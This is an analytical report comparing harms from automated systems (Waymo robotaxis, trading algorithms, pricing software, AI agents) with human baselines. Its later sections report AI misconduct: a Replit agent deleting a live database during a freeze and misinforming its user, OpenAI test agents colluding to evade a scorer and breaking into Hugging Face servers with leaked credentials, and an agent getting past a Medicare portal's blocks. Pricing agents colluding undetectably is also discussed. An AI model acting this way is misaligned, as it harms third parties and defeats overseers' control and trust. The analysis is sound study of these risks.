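Waymo cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by 28 August 2026, according to Metzger's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026). Nobody had found Waymo at fault in any of them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that in Dallas that month, for example, a human driver hit a man, who was then thrown into a Waymo car in the opposite lane. Although it seems unfair to blame the software for this crash, leaving such crashes out of Waymo's death rate alone would bias the comparison, because the human death rate also includes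 crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

A better benchmark is how often human drivers are involved in fatal crashes on similar streets. In the IIHS data, they were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer about 15% of the time. The comparison is also rough because the mileage stops in June and doesn't include Dallas. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't show that Waymo prevents deaths.

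Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to reach a conclusion about deaths. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied driverless cars, told The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* that reaching one would take a billion miles. The smaller the reduction in deaths, the more miles it takes to show it. For a 20% reduction, RAND's method would require about 5 billion miles, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020).

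Serious injuries are common enough to give a much clearer answer. Waymo's cars have had three crashes that caused them, while the company estimates that human drivers would have had 58. That difference can't plausibly be luck, even if the estimate is twice as high as it should be. Most things that prevent serious injuries also prevent deaths, so it would be surprising if Waymo's cars killed more people than average drivers do. The company has also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation can include only dangers that its designers know about.

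All these calculations also assume that past miles indicate how safe the current software is. *Driving to Safety* infers a car's safety from its mileage alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes later work on how much safe driving should add to what engineers already knew about a car, and how to allow for changes in the car or its use. On that view, 200 million safe miles on city streets add less confidence once a company installs new software or starts driving on freeways.

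### Faults that many cars share

The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports that Waymo issued its first recall in February 2024, after two of its cars crashed into the same truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. Two human drivers could also have done this, but only by a strange coincidence, whereas the two cars ran the same software.

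Later failures involved more cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. So many cars sent requests at once that some had to wait, which added to the congestion. Human drivers also slow down at dark junctions, but they don't all wait for confirmation from the same small group of people.

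That month Waymo also recalled about 3,000 cars because some of them had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while its red lights were still flashing. Four recalls in 2026 had similar causes:

| Fault | Recall | Cars recalled | Known failures | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving into flooded roads | May | 3,791 | One empty car | No injuries |
| Entering freeway work zones | June | 3,871 | 13 incidents | None in the recall filing |
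| Entering closed freeway lanes | November | 4,488 | 11 incidents | No collisions or injuries |
| Misunderstanding police hand signals | November | 4,488 | One collision described | One collision |

The flood recall followed a single incident on 20 April, when an empty car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when its whole fleet could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). No authority could impose such a restriction on thousands of human drivers within hours. But more cars still entered flooded streets, and Waymo had to pause its service in Georgia and Texas in May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

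The work-zone failures came in clusters. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists five in Phoenix on 19 April and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. In the second cluster, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Part of the cause was that the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June.

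The failures then returned. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard", and the company soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. The school bus repair may have failed too. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA is investigating the repair, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. This record makes the ability to repair every car at once less reassuring.

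The recall over police signals followed a collision on 8 May. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes how a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled, then moved off and hit another vehicle after passing traffic hid the officer from view. In November another Waymo car tried to pass police cars that were weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by the same manoeuvre as a newcomer to California, but slowing down and staying behind the police. One driver's memory is weak evidence about drivers in general, but it illustrates how common sense can fill a gap in someone's training.

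None of these recalls includes a comparison with human drivers. People also drive into floods and work zones, sometimes fatally, and nobody counts the drivers who enter a closed lane and leave it without hitting anything. Waymo's published safety comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has too few miles on them. The thirteen incidents might be more or fewer than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

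### The Cruise case

One badly handled crash can also take a whole fleet off the road. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi rolled about 20 feet to the kerb with the woman trapped beneath it. A human driver would probably have stayed where they were, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

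Cruise paid her about $10 million, and California fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened. Cruise stopped driverless operations that month, and General Motors closed it in December 2024. Human drivers have also dragged people, especially when fleeing a crash, but the cause here was new because the car carried out a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable if nobody had been underneath.

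The case also shows a weakness in all crash statistics for driverless cars. Researchers depend on companies to describe their own crashes, and Cruise did not fully disclose its worst one to regulators. This doesn't mean Waymo's reports are false. Serious crashes are harder to conceal than minor ones because they usually have witnesses and police records.

### Average harm and tail loss

The number of cars that share a fault is a poor guide to how many people it will hurt. Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in the work-zone recall had the defect, but only 13 incidents led to the recall, because the fault mattered only when a car met a particular kind of road closure. Even then, an injury required something more, such as a worker standing in the lane. More than 180 ordinary crashes that never led to a recall did injure people. Judging Waymo by its recalls would therefore exaggerate the injuries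 it has caused, though a count of injuries alone would leave out the blocked streets during the power cut.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average human drivers would on city streets in the places where Waymo has driven most. Their average marginal harm there is therefore negative. The evidence doesn't cover other companies or freeways, and it is only suggestive about deaths and about how Waymo's cars compare with careful drivers.

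Fewer injuries per mile also don't guarantee fewer injuries in total. If Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than that of human drivers, total injury crashes rise when its cars drive more than about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replace. That is unlikely when the passenger would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, but a ride that replaces a walk or a train journey replaces no human driving, so it adds some risk from the first mile. Waymo is therefore wrong to argue that its service could increase the number of crashes only by raising total traffic by more than 80%.

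Waymo's average injury-crash rate could remain much better than that of human drivers even after a rare disaster that overwhelmed a city's hospitals. Suppose a faulty update caused one in 50 of Waymo's 4,488 cars to have an injury crash on the same morning, for a total of about 90 crashes. Waymo estimates that it has had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, so it would take more than nine such mornings to cancel the benefit.

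Mileage is a poor guide to how likely a fleet-wide fault is to injure many people at once. Such a fault is a single event however many cars are on the road, so the relevant experience is measured in years. Waymo has run a public service since 2020 without a mass-injury event. Applying the same formula as for deaths to those six years gives an upper limit of 3.0 divided by 6, or one such event every two years. The true rate is probably far lower, but six years is too short to show that, particularly as the fleet was tiny for the first few.

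Companies can limit the danger by installing an update on a few cars first. Waymo took about two weeks to update its fleet after the work-zone failures, which would have given it some time to notice a new fault that appeared quickly. Updating gradually helps much less with a weakness that has gone unnoticed in every car for years and appears only during an unusual event, such as a citywide power cut.

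## Automated trading compared with human traders

Financial markets let software trade without approval for each order long before any city had driverless taxis. Usually a person decides what to buy or sell, and a program with fixed rules splits the order into pieces and sends them to the exchange. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), algorithmic trading automated the execution of human decisions, and only the current learning systems automate the decisions themselves. The history of algorithmic trading is therefore good evidence about speed and scale but poor evidence about software that works out its own strategy.

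Some trading data record whether a person or a program placed each order. Using such data, staff at the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2019), found that the automated share of trading had fallen in only one of the products they studied. The staff measured how much trading people and programs each did but didn't count errors, so their findings don't give accident rates for either. Most of the evidence for comparing the two comes from a few well-documented disasters.

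### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

By the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4%. They then fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Staff of the two main US market regulators investigated in the CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their summary, which appears in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), describes a large sale of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index:

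1. At 2:32 p.m. an investment company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Its program aimed to account for 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, which use very fast software to buy and sell all day, bought many of the first contracts. From 2:41 they began to sell some of them, and in about four minutes they traded nearly 140,000.
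3. This raised the market's volume, so the program sold faster, although there were not enough lasting buyers for what it had already sold.
4. The high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
5. The price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes when the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds. It then stabilised and began to recover.

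The program finished the sale in about 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using some manual orders and several programs that took account of price, time and volume. This is close to a same-tools comparison because the seller, the contract and the amount were the same. The automated sale was at least 15 times as fast.

But the earlier sale was also partly automated, and the market was under unusual stress on 6 May. The company could have told the program to slow down if the price fell, so the lack of a price limit probably mattered more than the lack of a human trader. Still, a person selling by hand would be very unlikely to sell faster and faster as the market collapsed, even without an instruction to stop.

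Other investors were selling too. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, while investors of the same broad type had together sold over 80,000 more than they had bought.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used transactions from more than 15,000 accounts to study how high-frequency traders behaved. They classified only 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, but those accounts did about 34% of the trading on the previous three days and 29% on the day of the crash. Together these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As the price fell, they kept to their usual trading pattern, which included selling about 2,000 contracts during some of the worst minutes. Slower intermediaries changed their pattern and kept what they had bought until after the pause.

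Kirilenko and colleagues sorted accounts by how they traded, not by whether a person or software placed the orders, so this is not a comparison of software with people. The slower group may have used software too.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the loss to a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

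The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded, so that it would stop once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of its system and did not retest the program, which no longer stopped when an order was complete. In July 2012 the company wrote new code that reused the setting that had turned on the old program. A technician installed the code on seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old program instead of the new code.

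Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second. Staff saw a large position growing but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which made those servers run the old program too. Knight lost an average of about $10 million for every minute it took to stop the orders, so the speed of trading made the failed fix much more expensive.

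A person who lost track of an order could also buy too many shares, but more slowly. Someone who placed an order every five seconds would have placed 540 in 45 minutes, and a colleague would have had a reasonable chance of noticing before the loss became serious. The SEC similarly warns that speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

People made most of the mistakes, though. The technician missed a server, and Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program by name, and nobody acted on them. Knight's software repeated an instruction that people had left in place and did not choose a strategy itself, so the case is a poor guide to how often an AI agent would choose badly.

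### A hidden bet and a mistyped order

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, lost more than ten times as much as Knight did. The bank's own inquiry, *Mission Green* (2008), dates the start of his fraud to 2005. He made unauthorised bets on shares and share indices and hid them with fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. The inquiry found 947 of these trades, along with forged emails that he had used to answer questions on seven occasions.

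By the end of 2007, Kerviel's hidden bets had made about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bet €49 billion that share indices would rise, although his desk's risk limit was €125 million. The bank discovered the position on 20 January and took three days to sell it, losing €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

The inquiry found no sign that Kerviel had stolen money, but higher reported profits could have meant a larger bonus. It found signs that an assistant had helped him, and concluded that managers had supervised him poorly but had not known about the fraud. Kerviel has implied that senior managers understood what was going on, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication, and the bank is not a neutral judge of whether they did.

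Other traders have done similar damage. *Rogue trader costs SG €4.9 billion* compares the Société Générale case with that of Nick Leeson, whose fraud cost Barings Bank $1.4 billion in 1995.

In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies by mistake. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK regulator, the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the amount into the box for the number of units.

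The order system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and the trader overrode every warning that could be overridden. Limits that the trader could not override blocked $255 billion. The other $189 billion went to a program meant to sell the shares gradually over the day, and further controls suspended $163 billion of that. The trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest 14 minutes after placing the order. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion, or about 0.3% of the original amount. Citigroup lost $48 million, and one index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the selling.

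| Case | Cause | Loss to the firm | Duration | Intent to deceive | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | A selling program that ignored price, in a nervous market | No single figure | About 20 minutes | None found | An automatic five-second pause stopped the fall |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | An old program that repeated orders | Over $460 million | 45 minutes | No | Staff eventually stopped the orders |
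| Kerviel, 2008 | A trader's hidden bets | €4.9 billion | From 2005 to January 2008 | Yes | The bank found the position and sold it |
| Citigroup, 2022 | A trader's typing error | $48 million | 14 minutes | No | Automatic limits blocked most of it, and the trader cancelled the rest |

Kerviel caused the largest loss, and concealment did more to make it possible than speed. The fault at Knight was much faster, but it wasn't hidden, so it lasted less than an hour. The obvious fear is that an AI agent might be as fast as Knight's software and as deceptive as Kerviel. None of these cases combines the two, so we can't use them to judge how bad that would be.

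Knight and Citigroup are a better comparison, because in both cases fast software carried out a human mistake. Citigroup's order was enormous, yet its loss was about a tenth of Knight's. Citigroup had automatic limits on what could reach the market, while Knight had almost none on its outgoing orders. This supports the argument that access matters more than who or what is acting, at least for accidents.

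The Citigroup case also involved both a person and software, since no trader could have sold shares in hundreds of companies by hand in 14 minutes. Before long, there may be few purely human traders left to compare with software. Four famous disasters can't show whether people or programs cause more harm per order.

### Higher prices without an agreement

Prices can also do harm when nobody has made a mistake. If two petrol stations agree to keep their prices high, they break competition law. But they may be able to keep prices high without any agreement, if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Cutting the price then pays only when

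extra profit per hour × hours until the rival responds > lost profit per hour × hours of price war

Suppose each station earns €50 an hour at a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €90 an hour until the rival responds, and then both earn €20 an hour during a day-long price war. If the rival's manager checks prices once a day, undercutting gains up to €960 and costs €720, so it is worthwhile. If software responds within five minutes, undercutting gains about €3 and still costs €720, so neither station has a reason to cut its price.

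In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that have worked well. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs trained this way learned, without communicating, to charge more than competitive prices and to punish rivals that undercut them. Researchers can test for punishment by forcing one program to cut its price and watching how the others respond. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes several studies of this kind, including one in which a more modern learning method reached high prices after much less training.

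The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four researchers, explain the method in an article with the same main title. There were four signs:

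- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to rivals
- how it responded to the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

A station counted as a user of the software if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, for example because they have more ambitious managers. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, assuming that head office often encourages or subsidises it. They estimated that the software raised profit margins by about 15%. Stations without a local competitor saw no such gain, which suggests that the software weakened competition instead of just improving how stations set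 prices. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40%. Those stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

This study comes fairly close to measuring marginal harm, because it compares similar stations in the same markets with and without the software. Its main weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations used the software. They also couldn't tell whether the stations in a market had all bought the same program, which might coordinate their prices through shared data.

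*Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, by Brown and MacKay, shows mathematically that fast automatic repricing can raise prices without the usual strategies of collusion, such as punishing rivals that cut prices. If a station's software will certainly match any price cut at once, its rivals gain little by cutting. The harm in Germany may therefore come from speed and commitment to a fixed rule, as in the older trading cases, rather than from learning.

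People also collude. Clark and Ershov note that the increase of almost 40% is in line with estimates of the effect of coordination in other petrol markets. By that measure, the software did about as much harm as successful human collusion. It may still add a lot of harm in total if it succeeds in markets where people would have responded too slowly or trusted one another too little to coordinate.

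High prices are a familiar harm, but pricing programs can cause them in a new way, by coordinating without communicating. Competition authorities usually look for communication between firms, such as a meeting or an email, because they can't observe the pricing rule in a manager's head. These programs leave no such evidence, and Clark and Ershov point out that a firm that adopted one independently would not break the competition laws of most countries. But authorities could test the software in simulated markets before a company uses it, and reject any program that punishes price cuts. The same test wouldn't work on managers, because they would behave well during it.

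Traders who know something about a share's true value normally compete to profit from that knowledge, which soon moves the price to the right level. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a 2025 study by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes how AI traders using reinforcement learning instead learned to react too weakly to what they knew. They made more than competitive profits, while prices became less informative and the market became less liquid, so others found it harder to trade without moving the price.

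The automated traders could come to hold back from aggressive trading in two ways. In the first, each held back because the others would punish aggressive trading, but this worked only under limited conditions, including that prices were not too efficient. In the second, the traders all had the same learning bias, which the researchers called "artificial stupidity", and they held back without any threat of punishment, even in efficient markets. This is an unusual correlated failure because the traders profit from their shared mistake at other investors' expense. A regulator looking for punishment strategies would also miss it. However, the comparison is with an ideal competitive market, and real human traders with private information may also be much less competitive than that.

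### Language models in markets

*LLM agents do not replicate human market traders* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models traded differently from people in experimental markets, even though their training data includes a great deal about how people behave in markets. The record of human traders may therefore be a poor guide to how such agents will behave. This difference doesn't in itself make the agents more harmful, because people panic and chase rising prices, and a market might be calmer without that.

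Collusion among language models may be hard to detect. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), a study of what language models learn from reinforcement learning in markets, cites earlier work arguing that monitoring a pricing agent's written reasoning cannot reveal collusion. If so, investigators would find an agent's reasoning less useful than a human cartel's emails.

Real accounts could provide a better comparison. Robinhood, for example, could compare each customer's results before and after connecting an AI agent. But market conditions would differ between the two periods, and people may connect an agent just when they want to take more risk. A fairer test would give agents to a random half of the customers who ask for one and make the others wait a few months.

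### Order limits and trading halts

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like errors or duplicates. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule covers customers' orders and the broker's own, and a person's typing error can breach a limit as easily as a program's fault can.

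The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. Its monitoring screen did not show the limit or give an automatic alert, so someone had to remember the figure and notice that the position had passed it. A limit that blocked orders would probably have prevented nearly all the loss.

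Citigroup's limits blocked some orders, but the London desk had no limit on the total value of a basket of shares, although the New York desk had had one since 2013. Human monitoring added little. The desk on duty escalated none of the 284 alerts about the order, and another team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million, according to the latter's *Final Notice* (2024). Together the fines exceeded the trading loss. Knight's fine was much smaller, at $12 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), but its trading loss had already brought the firm close to bankruptcy.

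Kerviel had a limit too, and the manager checked it properly. But the limit applied to the position in the bank's records, which the fictitious trades had made to look small. An AI agent with permission to edit the records used to check its own limit could exceed it in the same way, deliberately or through a bookkeeping error. The safest limits therefore apply to the orders themselves and use records that the trader can't change.

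A trading halt protects the whole market instead of one firm. During the five-second pause in the Flash Crash, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place, and the market then reopened with an auction. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so the pause probably helped mainly by giving software time to bring in more buyers. Regulators soon began a trial of longer halts for individual shares. If a price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in that share stopped across the US for five minutes, which gave people time to think.

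The halt had to apply everywhere because traders can go to another exchange. During the Flash Crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in several large companies' shares, but orders moved elsewhere and the prices kept falling. CME Group, which runs the exchange where E-mini futures trade, reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent.

Stopping automated trading can also make a fall in prices worse. As prices fell, many firms' trading systems paused automatically so that staff could check for errors. This was sensible for each firm, but so many withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. A few firms switched to manual trading, but volume had risen almost tenfold and their staff could handle only some of the shares. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those shortly before, but few other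 kinds of accident can be reversed afterwards in this way.

Order limits and trading halts do not stop trading algorithms from learning to collude, because each order can be within its limit and prices may never move fast enough to trigger a halt.

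## Incidents involving AI agents with computer access

Anyone with full access to a company's live database can delete it with one command. An engineer at GitLab did this in January 2017, and an AI agent built by Replit did it in July 2025.

GitLab hosts software projects for other companies. According to its published account, an engineer working late to repair a standby copy of the database meant to clear the data on the standby server but ran the command on the main server. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. GitLab then found that its regular backups weren't working, so it restored the database from a copy about six hours old that an engineer happened to have made by hand. The site was down for around 18 hours, and the lost changes affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

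Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from users' descriptions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to make an application. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's ordinary restore function.

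| | GitLab, 2017 | Replit, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | An engineer | An AI agent |
| Access | Main and standby database servers | The customer's live database |
| Instructions | Repair the standby copy | Change nothing without permission |
| What went wrong | The right command on the wrong server | A destructive command during a freeze |
| Harm | 18 hours offline and six hours of changes lost | One customer's data missing until he restored them |

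These two incidents fit the access argument fairly well. In both, no safeguard kept a destructive command from reaching live data, and the human did far more damage because thousands of customers depended on the same database. The main remedy Replit announced, automatically separating test and live databases, would also protect customers from a careless programmer.

But the agent's conduct was worse than the engineer's. Many engineers have typed a command in the wrong window, but few would knowingly break a freeze and then misinform the customer about the damage. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

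The problem has continued with newer models. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage, reports that several developers alleged that GPT-5.6 had deleted files and entire databases without permission.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a host of AI models and datasets, without being told to. There are two detailed accounts of the incident. Two people from METR, an independent AI evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI's own technical report covers the damage in more detail.

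The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. It proves that it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone without open access to the internet. Their main link to the outside was a shared internal service for installing software. The intrusion developed over five days:

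1. On 8 July, agents with tasks they could not solve began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave one another messages through the shared service.
2. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the automated scorer to read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained this way.
3. Hundreds of agents joined projects to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were close to running out of budget for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks.
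4. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet, and shared them.
5. On 11 July, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.
6. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest on 13 July.

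About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, at most about 6% of the 20,000 or more agents OpenAI had launched. About 700 joined the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but gave helping the other agents as a reason to join.

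The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for the answers to their tasks. METR found that the agents were more interested in how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. This fits Soham Mehta's claim that the agents feared detection, except that they were reasoning about an automated scorer, not people at OpenAI. OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade, so the flags they produced on the first night would have passed.

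The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of the live server units that process datasets, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also proposed a change to Hugging Face's private code, but it did not reach a released product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. With their access, the agents could probably have done much more harm, such as tampering with files that other developers download. They did little of this because it would not have helped them pass the test, which is not a reliable safeguard.

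### Safeguards, broken tasks and missed warnings

OpenAI had removed several protections so that the test would measure the models' full capabilities. The test had no filter to block dangerous hacking work, no standard product instructions and no second model reviewing risky actions. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its usual safeguards reduced.

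In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software of its ordinary products. The company calls some of these results preliminary, and it has an obvious interest in showing that its products are safe.

The test also pushed agents towards cheating. It has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round restrictions when a task was broken. Some human employees would also behave badly if their employer paid bonuses for results and never asked about methods.

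OpenAI staff had chances to stop the agents. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the shared service as a message board. They advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service offline, and the company found that they had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed this kind of testing on 7 July, one day before the agents found another way through. It did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion.

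METR's investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their work. They had around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the reading agents had lied.

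The records were also incomplete. The transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and about 7% of them contain faked entries. The fakes the investigators found were small tests, but better ones would have been harder to find. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions except where noted. The extent of the break-in was outside METR's remit, so the damage figures come from OpenAI, which hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings.

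### What human hackers would have needed

Human intruders also find exposed passwords, discover unknown flaws and move from one machine to the next. OpenAI compares the agents' behaviour with coordinated attacks by people. A skilled team could therefore have caused the same kind of harm, but it is unclear how many people and how much time it would have needed.

Nobody seems to have measured this. As a guess, ten specialists might have done it in four weeks. Those 1,600 hours would cost $96,000 at $60 an hour, about the professional rate in Lin and colleagues' university experiment. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but an organised criminal gang or an intelligence agency could afford it. Either would find it harder to match the 13 hours between the first foothold and wide control, though a well-prepared team might manage that too.

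Matching the number of agents would be much harder. Hiring 700 people for one eight-hour day each would cost $336,000, and someone would first have to find that many with the right skills. They would also have trouble keeping up with one another. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting files, and a person who spent 15 seconds on each would need more than 260 hours to read them all.

Secrecy would be even harder. If each of 700 conspirators had only a 1% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one did would be 99.9%.

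But a competent gang would not recruit 700 people. With ten members and the same 1% risk per member, it would have a 90% chance of staying secret. It is also unclear how much the agents gained from their numbers. METR thinks they reached some goals together that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, and some experiments needed agents willing to sacrifice their own tasks. But the agents also duplicated work and got into conflicts, and by the end of the period METR studied they still had no general way to fool the scorer. It is therefore not clear that the damage came from the features people would find hardest to match.

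The right baseline for a routine test is a professional security tester, not a criminal gang. If OpenAI had given the same exercises to professional testers, those with impossible tasks would probably have complained or given up, because breaking into another company to find out how an exercise is marked would mean risking prison for a better score. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' experiment all stayed inside the network they had permission to test. The agents, which were constantly supervised, did too.

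The agents clearly caused more harm than human testers would have caused doing the same job. They may have caused less than criminals with the same access, who would have looked for something to sell or hold to ransom. The intrusion was a familiar kind of harm with a new cause. Companies usually defend themselves against people who want something from them, and Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from software that was trying to pass a test somewhere else.

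### The Australian Medicare portal

A smaller case has caused more argument about what a person could have done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending visited a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The agent used the public internet and had no account on the site.

The Australian government described an OpenAI agent's access to a Medicare web portal as a hack. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the site kept blocking the agent's requests and the agent "found a way around those blocks". His deputy, Richard Marles, compared it to scaling a fence but described the impact as relatively minor. OpenAI said its models had taken actions the company did not intend. The agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and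 OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

*Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) then offered a more innocent explanation. Archived copies of the site's code showed that the site sent anyone requesting these statistics to a page that required no login. The same public code contained internal file names, and the files that the agent had supposedly written to the server might have been charts that the site created for every visitor. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. If this explanation is right, a researcher clicking through the site would have reached the same page, and the agent added no harm.

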